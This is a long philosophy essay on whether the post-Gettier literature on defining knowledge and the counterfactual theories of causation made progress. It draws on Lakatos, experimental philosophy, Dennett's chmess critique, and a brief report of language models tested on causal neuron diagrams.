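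Verhaegh's history also helps the critics, because it shows that the Gettier problem depended on a fairly new idea of what epistemology was for. Gettier assumed that the ordinary word "know" has a strict definition and that we can test a definition by asking what we would say about imaginary cases. Both assumptions had recently been controversial. Russell thought the word could not be made precise, and Wittgenstein denied that everyday concepts have strict definitions. Ayer, Woozley and Malcolm also debated the conditions for knowledge without tying them to any further goal, such as answering the sceptic.

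Cases like Gettier's were much older than his paper. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water but, on reaching the spot, happen to find real water under a rock. Russell described someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. According to Dutant, Russell presented this as a true belief that isn't knowledge, not as an objection to JTB.

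### Two tests from Lakatos

We need a standard of progress to decide whether the repairs amounted to any. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics at the London School of Economics, offered two that are useful here.

He published *Proofs and Refutations* as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, just as the first replies to Gettier were appearing. It is a dialogue between a teacher and his students about a formula of Euler's. Take a solid with flat faces, and let V, E and F be the numbers of its vertices, edges and faces. Then

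V − E + F = 2.

A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. This lowers the total by one, so the flat network should give V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
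3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in an order that keeps the total the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The students then produce counterexamples, such as a picture frame with mitred corners. It has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F is 0. One response is "monster-barring", or insisting that a frame isn't a real polyhedron. Another is to retreat to a safe class of solids, such as convex ones. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. Here, the proof removes a face and stretches the rest out flat, which can't be done with a picture frame. The theorem then covers many solids that aren't convex and also explains why the frame is different. The counterexamples led mathematicians to a better concept than the one they started with. They went on to study V − E + F as a property in its own right,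 which is 2 for any surface that can be deformed into a sphere and 0 for a ring.

The Gettier literature looks similar but lacked a proof. Nobody had derived, step by step, that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge, so a counterexample couldn't show which step was wrong. When the case of the lying Mrs Grabit refuted one of Lehrer and Paxson's definitions, they had little except the case itself to guide the next clause. Zagzebski's recipe comes closest to what Lakatos wanted, because it traces many of the failures to one assumption, that a belief can meet all the other conditions for knowledge and still be false. But it appeared 31 years after Gettier's paper, and it doesn't supply a new definition.

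Lakatos's other test, from 1970, applies to research programmes in science. Each programme has a hard core of claims its members won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is **progressive** if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions turn out to be true. Newton's followers, for instance, predicted the return of Halley's comet. A programme is **degenerating** if the adjustments only accommodate problems that have already come up.

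It isn't obvious what counts as a new fact in philosophy, but a reasonable substitute is a correct verdict about a case, or an explanation of something, that the theory wasn't designed to give. If the hard core is the claim that we can define knowledge as true belief plus something else, the programme did badly by this standard. Clark's fourth condition handled Gettier's own cases but failed on the next few, and later definitions tended to do the same. After six decades, no analysis is widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

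Some of the ideas in the protective belt did better. Fred Dretske argued that requiring reliability instead of justification makes it easier to see how animals can know things. Nozick's sensitivity condition had consequences for scepticism. Suppose George can see his hands. If he had lost them in an accident, he wouldn't believe that he had them, so he can know that he has hands. But if a demon were deceiving him about everything, he would still believe that there was no demon, so he can't know that there isn't one. Most epistemologists find this combination unacceptable and reject the condition, but it did at least have a consequence they could dispute. Under Sosa's safety condition, George can know both things, as long as there is no realistic danger of a demon deceiving him.

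Safety has succeeded partly because it is vague. Juan Comesaña imagined a Halloween party whose host doesn't want a man called Michael to find it. Judy gives everyone the same correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move. One guest almost came dressed as Michael, in which case the directions would have misled him. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can answer that this possibility wasn't "near" in the relevant sense. Williamson even accepts that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether her belief is safe. If so, safety can't settle a disputed case, and on Lakatos's test it gets no credit for being consistent with the answer.

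### What philosophers learned from the failures

Even people who think the repairs failed usually say that Gettier succeeded. Hazlett notes that philosophers sometimes cite Gettier's conclusion as an example of philosophical progress, and nearly all epistemologists accept it. Dutant thinks they also agree on something more general, since almost every later account of knowledge includes a condition that only true beliefs can meet, such as safety or a causal link to the fact. Most philosophers kept this requirement from classical infallibilism but gave up the idea that the believer can always tell whether she has met it.

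*Post-Gettier Epistemology* (2019), a chapter in a Cambridge history of recent philosophy, concedes that an endless supply of clever counterexamples can look like a competition to eliminate proposed analyses of knowledge. It argues that the failed analyses still taught philosophers a lot, because each failure drove them to think about knowledge in new ways.

Several general defences of philosophy support this view. In *What Philosophers Know* (2009), Gary Gutting argued that philosophers know a substantial amount even where they disagree about the big questions, including which distinctions matter and which ways of stating a view fail. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar pointed out that when philosophers solve a problem, another on the same topic tends to replace it, so they can appear to be stuck on the old one. Answering "Is justified true belief enough for knowledge?" is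 therefore progress even if the next question, "What would be enough?", remains open.

Williamson argues that we should look for progress in better models as well as in exceptionless laws. In 2013 he constructed simple formal models of knowledge and justified belief in which a person can have a justified true belief without knowing. Someone who accepts their assumptions has a reason to reject the definition of knowledge as justified true belief without relying on a reaction to Gettier's stories about Smith and Jones.

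Gutting's defence is too permissive if we apply it to every failed definition. If learning that a formulation fails always counts as progress, then philosophers can make as much progress as they like by proposing bad definitions and refuting them. The defence works better for failures from which philosophers learned something general, as they did from Zagzebski's argument, than for the discovery that another added clause doesn't handle another raffle example.

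It is also hard to know how much credit the literature deserves for its by-products. Ramsey explained knowledge in terms of reliability in 1931, without the Gettier problem to prompt him. But Dutant says this "brilliant anticipation" had little influence at the time. Perhaps the Gettier literature's contribution was to make philosophers need a theory like reliabilism.

The lack of an agreed analysis also led some philosophers to change the question. Edward Craig (1990) asked what we need the concept of knowledge for, and suggested that we use it to flag good informants. Hilary Kornblith (2002) treated knowledge as a natural kind that scientists could investigate, like a chemical substance. Both were willing to accept some counterintuitive verdicts about cases, unlike most of the people who proposed and refuted definitions.

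### Whether a theory can overrule a case

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that epistemologists gave in to counterexamples too quickly. He contrasts epistemology, where philosophers usually reject a theory over a single case, with moral philosophy. Utilitarianism, for example, implies that it would sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, which seems wrong to almost everyone. This counts against the theory, but few people think it settles the matter immediately.

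Weatherson thinks the moral philosophers have the better practice, because our judgments about cases can be wrong even when everyone shares them. People used to classify whales as fish and would have said that the sun is not a star. They weren't using the words in a different sense. They were mistaken, because the most important similarities among fish don't extend to whales. He therefore judges a philosophical theory by four standards:

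1. It should conflict with few of our intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones. A conflict does less damage if we can explain why the mistaken intuition is tempting.
2. It shouldn't have unacceptable theoretical consequences, such as making the right decision depend on how someone describes the options.
3. It should analyse a theoretically important concept in terms of other important concepts.
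4. It should be simple.

The JTB definition does poorly on the first standard, but Weatherson thinks it may beat its rivals on the other three. He relies on a theory of meaning from David Lewis, on which a word refers to whatever property best combines fit with our usage and "naturalness". A property is natural, roughly, if it is simple and marks a real division in the world. If no natural property fits our use of "know" exactly, the word may refer to justified true belief because no other natural property comes as close.

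On this theory, the failure of the repairs is evidence for the original definition. If a natural property matched our verdicts about Gettier cases, Weatherson would expect the search to have found it by now. So the record that makes critics suspect stagnation suggests to him that philosophers should have kept JTB and explained why Gettier cases mislead us. He doesn't quite endorse this, calling it possible, though "perhaps not likely", that we should keep the JTB definition.

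We can't easily measure naturalness. In 2009, Weinberg and Stephen Crowley objected that it is hard to say whether justified true belief is more natural than true belief from a reliable source, or even how we would find out, as Weinberg recalls in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*. Knowledge itself might also be more natural than either, in which case Lewis's theory of meaning would favour Williamson's refusal to define knowledge.

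Weatherson also claims that virtually all counterexamples since Gettier are cases that meet a definition without being knowledge, and he takes this as evidence that "know" doesn't have a loose family of uses, as "game" does. The record is less one-sided than he claims, since the examples of Lehrer's office, Mrs Grabit's lie and Oscar's dachshund are all cases of knowledge that a definition wrongly excluded.

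### Whether other people share the verdicts

Weatherson assumes for the sake of argument that everyone agrees that people in Gettier cases don't know. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported evidence that people disagree about this. They gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for many years. Bob isn't aware that someone recently stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

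| Students' background | Number | "Really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

Two of the original groups had only 23 people each, and the cultural difference didn't replicate, as Weinberg himself now says. If it had, much of the Gettier literature might have been a study of how one culture uses the word "know". Several teams, including Jennifer Nagel and her colleagues and Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, looked for cultural differences and found that people, whatever their background, generally denied that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge.

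Edouard Machery and his colleagues then tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan on two Gettier cases with similar structures. For both cases, well under half of the participants in each country attributed knowledge. A larger study by Machery's group covered 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, and again found that the Gettier verdict was widespread.

But the verdict is weaker than philosophers had assumed. In the four-country study, people were often more willing to attribute knowledge in a Gettier case than when the belief was simply false. Outside the United States, they were also more willing to attribute it in one of the two stories than in the other. Machery's group found that people are less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they have just read about a justified false belief. The group also found that people are less inclined to deny it when the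 belief comes from a stopped clock than when it comes from someone's testimony. Nagel's team found that a Gettier story lowered attributions of knowledge only about as much as merely mentioning a sceptical possibility did.

Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman (2012) found the effect only when the person's evidence had been bad from the start. It disappeared when the evidence had been good and circumstances then changed without the person noticing. Derek Powell and his colleagues (2013) tested people's memory instead of asking for an immediate verdict. People read that a detective *thought* a suspect was guilty, did a distracting task, and then filled in the missing verb. In one Gettier story, nearly half wrongly remembered the verb as "knew", though this didn't happen in all the stories.

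John Turri found in a 2013 study that people who read an ordinary Gettier story were close to neutral about whether the character had knowledge. When he presented the story in a way that brought out its structure, people tended to deny that the character had knowledge. He suggests giving more weight to the responses of people who have noticed the structure.

In 2015, Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw varied how closely the fact that makes a belief true resembles the one the believer had in mind. If someone's pen is secretly swapped for a nearly identical one, many people still say he knows he has a pen. If the original fact is that Jones owns a Ford and the substitute is that Brown is in Barcelona, very few say that Smith knows. Weinberg doubts that such resemblance belongs in a theory of knowledge, and counts it as noise. Turri and his colleagues draw a more positive lesson, that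 people deny knowledge when luck changes the explanation of why the belief is true and mostly don't when luck only threatens to.

These results answer one version of the charge against the Gettier literature, that philosophers invented the verdict about Smith. People all over the world with no stake in the debate tend to reach it too. But agreement doesn't show that the verdict is correct. Many people also judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Weinberg concludes that JTB is still viable, though he doesn't argue that it is true.

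The experiments are more damaging to some of the later steps in the literature. Studies by David Colaço and his colleagues (2014) and by Turri's group suggest that most people would say Henry knows he is looking at a barn, even though he is surrounded by fakes. Weinberg finds very little evidence that people generally think the person in such cases lacks knowledge. Yet this case made Goldman give up his causal theory, and philosophers used it for decades to test later theories. It was a problem for Sosa's virtue account because the account seemed to imply that Henry knows, which most people outside philosophy would apparently have accepted.

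## Why a definition that fits the known cases may still be wrong

Knowledge might just be unusually hard to define. Causation is a useful second case, because philosophers have spent about fifty years trying to define an "actual cause", an event that brought about a particular outcome. A court that asks whose shot killed the victim is looking for an actual cause, whereas "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim.

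David Lewis set the terms of the debate in *Causation* (1973). The dominant theories at the time defined causes through regularities in nature, and he doubted that anyone could save them without "piling on the epicycles". He started instead from the idea that a cause makes a difference. For two separate events c and e that both happened, his definition has two steps:

1. e *depends* on c if and only if e would not have happened without c.
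2. c *causes* e if and only if a chain of events leads from c to e, each depending on the one before.

Lewis decided what would have happened without c by looking at the possible situations that lack c but are otherwise most like the real one. Normally this means keeping the past as it was until just before c.

### Suzy and Billy

Lewis needed the second step because of preemption, in which one event causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. Suppose Suzy and Billy each have a rock, and Billy will throw his at a bottle only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. Suzy throws, Billy puts his rock down, and the bottle shatters. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. But her rock's flight depends on her throw, and the shattering depends on the flight, since Billy has put his rock down by then, so the throw and the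 shattering are linked by the chain Lewis needs. This is **early preemption**, because something cuts off the backup before the main process finishes.

In **late preemption**, both children throw rocks at the bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's then flies through where the bottle was. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, obviously caused the shattering, but no chain of dependence links the two. At every moment of her rock's flight, Billy's rock is also on its way, so the bottle would have shattered anyway.

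Lewis rejected the obvious repair, which is to say that Billy's rock would have caused a different shattering a moment later. He thought this made too many things causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, a victim who ate dinner would have died a slightly different death without it, so the dinner counts as a cause of death.

In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed another repair, "quasi-dependence". If Suzy made the same throw with Billy absent, the shattering would depend on her throw, and the process from throw to shattering would be the same as in the original case. So Lewis counted the original process as causal too.

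Jonathan Schaffer then discovered a kind of case called "trumping". In Lewis's example, which came from Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. But the process from the sergeant's shout to the advance may also run to completion, just as it would if the major had been silent. By the quasi-dependence definition, the sergeant is then also a cause. Lewis admitted that the major's order might block the sergeant's somewhere in the soldiers' brains, but he thought the mere possibility that it doesn't was enough to refute his definition.

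Lewis revised his definition again in *Causation As Influence* (2000). Now c influences e if a range of slightly different versions of c would have led to different versions of e, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, the bottle would have shattered differently, but a heavier rock from Billy would have made almost no difference. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whatever the sergeant shouted. By Lakatos's standard, the definition earns little credit for handling trumping, because Lewis already knew about trumping when he wrote it.

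The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the objections that followed. If Billy had thrown much earlier, he would have changed the shattering too. Lewis has to reply that such a throw is too different from the real one to count, but he doesn't say how different is too different. (The safety condition on knowledge had the same problem with the word "easily".) The definition also still counts some things as causes that it shouldn't. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when the fire happens, so the definition counts it as a cause of the fire.

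Lewis didn't always revise his theory when a case seemed to refute it. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and his ducking was a cause of his walking on, so on Lewis's chain account the boulder caused him to walk on. Many philosophers take this as a counterexample. Lewis defended the account and tried to explain why cases of this kind mislead us. Weatherson thought epistemologists should have considered doing the same with Gettier cases.

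### The same cycle with equations

Most philosophers working on the problem now use structural equations, which state how each event in a case depends on others. For late preemption there are three:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws AND Suzy's rock does not hit
- The bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits OR Billy's rock hits

We test whether Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing she didn't throw, while holding fixed what actually happened off the path from her throw to the shattering, namely that Billy's rock didn't hit. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause. We test Billy's throw the same way, removing it while holding fixed that Suzy's rock hit. The bottle still shatters, so his throw wasn't a cause.

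This solves late preemption, but it fails if the two rocks hit the bottle at the same time. If either hit is held fixed, the bottle breaks whether or not the other child throws, so the test counts neither child as a cause. Christopher Hitchcock therefore allowed the test to hold events at values they could have had but didn't, such as Billy not throwing. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential definition of this kind in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015.

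*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four versions of one clause used in definitions of causation, and describes an ongoing cycle of proposals and counterexamples. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) adds a more abstract definition, in which, roughly, A caused B if, given some suitable further condition C, B would not have happened without A.

So the cycle of counterexample and repair isn't limited to definitions of knowledge. Zagzebski's explanation doesn't apply to causation, though, because her recipe for counterexamples depends on the gap between being justified and being right, and causation has no obvious equivalent.

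### Counting the cases

In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues proposed an explanation that could apply to both literatures. They argued that philosophers generalize from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that cases with more causes raise new puzzles. They also thought the usual diagrams were nearly always ambiguous, and saw no reason to treat philosophers' verdicts as authoritative. They didn't deny that a correct definition might exist, only that this method would find it.

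To see how small the fraction is, suppose an effect has n possible causes, each of which either happens or doesn't. Two causes have four combinations: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The effect either happens or doesn't for each combination, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of dependence. The bottle and the two throws fit one of these patterns, "it happens if at least one cause does". In general, n causes have 2^n combinations and therefore 2^(2^n) patterns.

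| Possible causes | Combinations | Patterns of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

These numbers include some patterns more than once, since many differ only in which cause has which name. If we count those as one, four causes give 3,984 patterns instead of 65,536. But the numbers also leave out differences between cases that share a pattern. Late preemption and two rocks hitting together have the same pattern, because in both cases the bottle shatters if at least one child throws. We judge them differently because of what happens between the throws and the shattering.

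Even the intermediate events may not settle the verdict. If neither your gardener nor the Queen waters your flowers, and either could have saved them, many people say that only the gardener's failure killed them. (Lewis would have said that both failures were causes and that it is merely odd to mention the Queen.)

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) say in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* that the standard reference book, by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, discusses about 50 diagrams.

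Statistical modelers call this problem overfitting. A model with enough adjustable parts can match the examples used to build it, including their accidental features, and then do badly on new ones. Modelers guard against this by keeping some examples back for a final test. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes, passing is no longer good evidence that it will work on new examples. Philosophers tend to use the same famous cases both to design a definition and to argue for it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) complains that proponents of the successors to Pearl's first definition typically collect examples that existing definitions get wrong and construct a new definition that gets them right. Weinberg compares the Gettier literature to curve-fitting for similar reasons.

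The comparison isn't exact, because philosophers get new test cases from rivals trying to refute them. Trumping was one, and quasi-dependence failed on it. We would expect an overfitted definition to fail this way, though a definition can also fail on a new case simply because it is wrong.

### What a few good cases can do

A defender of the method can reply that we may learn more from 50 well-chosen cases than from thousands of random ones. Most of the 65,536 patterns would be tedious, and rival definitions would probably give the same verdict on many of them, so philosophers look for cases where the verdicts differ. If each new case eliminated half of the remaining candidates, twenty cases would cut a million candidates down to one. Trumping may have eliminated many candidates in a similar way. Lewis described a "small industry" of solutions based on the assumption that the backup process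 is always cut short, and he thought trumping showed that none of them could be a general solution.

I find this convincing as a defence of counterexamples, but it gives less support to the definition that survives them. That definition is only known to be better than the rivals somebody thought of. The cases are also a biased sample, since philosophers prefer ones with clear verdicts. Lewis set aside cases like the two rocks hitting together because he thought it was unclear what to say about them. A definition could therefore fit every clear case and still give arbitrary answers about the rest.

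Defenders can also point out that computer scientists use definitions of actual cause that owe a lot to cases like Suzy and Billy. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), for example, presents approximate algorithms for finding the actual causes of an outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists built these definitions on structural equations. The equations are weak evidence that philosophy has been useful elsewhere, because social and biomedical scientists were using them in the 1930s and 1940s, long before Lewis wrote about causation. So people outside philosophy do care about such definitions, but that doesn't show the definitions are right, since an algorithm that applies a mistaken definition will find the wrong causes.

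### Language models and the philosophers' diagrams

Vervoort and Nikolaev used this literature to test language models. In a neuron diagram, circles stand for events, arrows show which events trigger which, and lines ending in a dot show which events block which. The researchers took 25 diagrams, some from Paul and Hall and some of their own, and turned each into sentences such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2." Then they asked the models whether the last event happens and what causes it to happen or not.

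GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in only one diagram. The later models did better:

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The last three models had to name only the earliest causes, in a sentence or two and without reasoning steps, so their scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. All four models, now well out of date, did much worse on the most complex diagrams. Vervoort and Nikolaev had made up those diagrams themselves, so the cause could be either complexity or unfamiliarity. In a small follow-up with two of the models, replacing the letters with invented names like "Aness" made no difference, so those two weren't just recalling familiar wording.

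The answer key is a bigger problem. It rests on Paul and Hall's verdicts where they discuss a diagram, on Vervoort and Nikolaev's own judgment where they don't, and on a new definition that agrees with both. Under this definition, X is a cause of Y if removing X would remove Y while we keep everything unconnected with X fixed. If X happened and has more than one outgoing connection, we must also keep any blocked event on an indirect path blocked. Further rules determine which path is direct.

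Vervoort and Nikolaev found this definition by trying candidates on the diagrams and looking for patterns, so its perfect fit with the same 25 diagrams is weak evidence that it is right. They acknowledge that it may seem ad hoc and say a more natural one will follow. They also found another diagram in Paul and Hall's book that might require adding a clause to the definition.

One of the 25 diagrams has the same structure as the boulder and the hiker. DeepSeek-R1 counted the event corresponding to the boulder as a cause, so it didn't get full marks. But Lewis would have given the same answer, so the score on this diagram partly measures whether a model's answer agrees with Lewis or with his critics.

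Vervoort and Nikolaev suggest generating larger diagrams by computer and marking the answers with a program that applies the definition. This program would grade cases that no philosopher has judged, and a model would lose marks for answers that didn't match the definition, even if the definition was wrong.

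## Puzzles that matter only to philosophers

Some critics of academic philosophy complain that philosophers spend their time on questions nobody else has any reason to ask. This is different from complaining that their answers are wrong. A definition of causation may be wrong, for example, but courts and programmers need one.

A self-generated puzzle is a problem that exists only because of earlier moves in a professional literature and doesn't matter outside it. One candidate comes from Lehrer and Paxson's definition of knowledge, which includes a clause meant to stop Mrs Grabit's lie from undermining a person's knowledge. Only because of that clause did epistemologists have to ask whether a false belief about one's birthplace lets the lie undermine that knowledge after all. The answer won't change how anyone outside epistemology acts.

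Other kinds of problem can look just as pointless to a layperson. A technical problem, such as one about encryption, takes training to understand, but a lot may depend on it. An abstract problem concerns things in general, but some abstract problems, such as whether anyone has free will, are ones that people ask about without having read any philosophy. An unpopular problem, such as how to classify engine parts, may be dull and still need an answer.

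### Dennett's invented game

The best-known version of the complaint is *Higher Order Truths about Chmess* (2007), a short essay of advice to graduate students by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University. It begins with truths about chess that follow from the rules alone, such as that White has exactly twenty possible first moves, or that a king and a single bishop can't checkmate a lone king. Some of these truths are hard to find. A computer discovered a guaranteed win that takes more than two hundred moves without a capture, which nobody had imagined was possible.

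Dennett then invents chmess, which is the same as chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction. Chmess also has infinitely many truths, and they are just as hard to discover. If people started looking for them, they would make mistakes, and others would publish corrections. Soon there would be "higher order" truths, for instance that Smith's criticism of Jones's proof relies on a lemma of Brown's that Garfinkle has challenged. This work could take brilliance. Dennett objects by quoting a maxim of the psychologist Donald Hebb, "If it isn't worth doing, it isn't worth doing well."

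The two games differ by a single square, so nobody could tell from the quality of the reasoning which one was worth studying. Chess matters because people play it, but which games people play can change. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer announced a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and some of the world's best players now compete at it.

Dennett suggests two tests for whether a philosophical debate is like chmess:

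1. Can anybody outside academic philosophy be made to care who is right?
2. Do bright undergraduates with no background in the subject see the point when someone teaches it to them?

He calls these warning signs and expects some worthwhile topics to fail them. He avoids naming any current debate that fails, though he thinks every philosopher could name one and that they would disagree about which. The abstract of the journal version, *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), says that "many projects in contemporary philosophy" are puzzles of this sort, but the essay has no count or survey to support "many".

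The essay describes how able people get drawn in. A bright student isn't sure she has any talent for philosophy. Her professor gives her an A for a paper on a fashionable topic and tells her she does. She and other students who are good at that debate learn its rules and set aside their doubts about its assumptions "for the sake of argument". For her first publication she picks an easy target, a slight overstatement by an eminent philosopher whom Dennett calls Goofmaker. A dozen others do the same. Once they have cited and answered one another, she is an expert on how to deal with responses to Goofmaker. Her teachers and friends are unlikely to tell her to stop, because they are good at the same thing and want it to continue.

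If Dennett is right, praise from teachers and classmates can start the drift before she submits anything to a journal. His evidence is thin, though. He mentions the promising philosophers around J. L. Austin at Oxford, whose clever papers on ordinary language were mostly forgotten within years, but most papers in any field are soon forgotten. Walter Veit gives a career reason for conforming. In *The End of Analytic Philosophy*, his reply to Bright's essay of the same name, he says he put off writing the reply for almost five years because a job candidate has little to gain from criticizing the methods of the people on hiring committees. He wrote journal articles instead.

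### What other critics think went wrong

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that many of the problems philosophers discussed in his day had lost the point they once had, whereas chmess never had one. In *The Need for A Recovery of Philosophy*, Dewey (1917) observed that philosophers are unusually conservative about their problems, more so than about their solutions. He partly blamed teaching, because professors tend to present philosophy through the great systems of the past and dwell on the points that divided them, which are easy to define. Students then learn to discuss other people's views instead of responding to the world directly.

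Dewey's main example was the problem of how a mind can know an external world. He thought the problem depended on an outdated picture in which experience is private and happens inside a spectator. A living creature is already part of the world and has to act on it to survive, so he saw no general gap between mind and world for philosophers to explain. He wanted philosophy to stop being "a device for dealing with the problems of philosophers" and to become a method for dealing with everyone's. But he conceded that work on artificial problems had produced ideas that our culture can't do without.

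The philosopher of science Karl Popper also blamed teaching, but he counted more problems as genuine, including some with no practical use. He held that real philosophical problems always grow out of urgent problems outside philosophy, whether in mathematics, cosmology or politics, and die when those problems are no longer felt. One of his examples was Plato's theory of Forms, roughly the view that ordinary things are imperfect copies of perfect, unchanging originals. Popper connected it with a crisis in Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans had held that all things are, in essence, whole numbers or ratios of them, and then someone discovered that no such ratio gives the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side. A student who has never heard of this may learn to talk like Plato without having a problem that Plato's theory would solve.

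Philosophers usually treat metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language as the core of their subject, with applied questions at the edge. Philip Kitcher would put questions that matter to science and to human life at the centre, and value the traditional core mainly for its help with them. His book *What's the Use of Philosophy?* (2023) opens with an allegory, retold in Kieran Setiya's London Review of Books review, about musicians who come to care only about technique. They regard a performance of Beethoven as trivial compared with playing "Multi-Scale 937" in record time. In a letter replying to Setiya, Kitcher says the prominent journals are full of articles on "A's defence of Y-ism against B's version of the Z-objection".

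Peter Unger, himself a metaphysician, objected to the content of the answers. In *Empty Ideas* (2014) he argued that most of the theses analytic philosophers defend are "concretely empty", meaning that concrete reality would be no different whether they were true or false. Suppose someone shapes a lump of clay into a statue, and philosophers disagree about whether there is now one object on the table or two. Both sides expect the table to bear the same weight. Many people who have never studied philosophy enjoy arguing about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. That question would pass both of Dennett's tests, but it is a good candidate for being empty by Unger's standard.

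Susan Haack worries less about individual problems than about the lack of connections between them. In a 2013 lecture at Münster, excerpted in *The Fragmentation of Philosophy, the Road to Reintegration* (2016), she recalls someone asking in surprise, "You don't have an area?" She advises philosophers to read novels, newspapers, history and long-dead authors, and to listen to people in other areas and countries. In the opening of the lecture, reproduced in *APP is Not Alone 4*, she quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that mastering any branch of knowledge requires mastering the branches next to it. Fragmentation also makes Dennett's first test harder to apply, because if even philosophers in other specialties can't follow a debate, outsiders' indifference is weak evidence about its value.

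In *The End of Analytic Philosophy*, Liam Kofi Bright describes a loss of confidence among younger philosophers, who doubt that their field can solve its problems, that anyone can reform it so that it can, and that the problems are worth solving. Only the third doubt resembles Dennett's complaint, and Bright thinks it helps explain an "applied turn" towards subjects such as injustice and propaganda. Philosophers want to be able to justify a new post to a dean with something better than a theory of how words refer to things.

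Setiya says that only about 10 per cent of recently advertised posts were in the core areas that Kitcher criticizes, compared with more than 30 per cent in moral, social and political philosophy. Many philosophers have therefore already moved in roughly the direction Kitcher recommends. Bright, whose own work is largely of this kind, doubts that such work will achieve much. A philosopher's paper on a subject that matters to the public, such as propaganda, may still matter only to other philosophers who write about it.

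### Four hard cases for Dennett's tests

The tests can flag a worthwhile problem as chmess (a false positive) or fail to flag a worthless one (a false negative).

Early mathematical logic looks like a false positive. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published what many regard as the first modern system of logic, but hardly anyone wanted to learn its two-dimensional notation. Judged by public interest at the time, it would have seemed a subject for students to avoid. Half a century later, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. To do so, he had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is, and he described a single machine that could carry out any of them, which is the idea behind the general-purpose computer.

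Popper's criterion handles Frege's case better. Frege asked what arithmetic rests on, which was a problem for mathematicians whether or not philosophers took it up. Even Dennett's first test might give the right answer if mathematicians count as outsiders. His wording allows this, since he asks about people outside academic philosophy, but counting mathematicians makes the test much easier to pass.

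**Newcomb's problem**, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises the opposite difficulty. You can see $1,000 in an open box. A closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is almost always right has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if they guessed you would take that box alone.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. People who take only the closed box then average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000. This is a reason to take only the closed box. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you will get $1,000 more if you take both.

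This puzzle easily passes both tests. After Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, readers sent so many letters that he asked Nozick to respond to them. Beginners usually see the difficulty within minutes. But people also enjoy crosswords, so the puzzle's popularity isn't evidence either way about whether it matters. Nobody has met a predictor like this one, so the puzzle's defenders need to find the same conflict elsewhere to show that it matters. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the conflict arises when two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to betray the other. Your loyalty would be strong evidence that the other prisoner is loyal too, though it wouldn't cause that loyalty. If Lewis was right, the puzzle bears on when people should cooperate.

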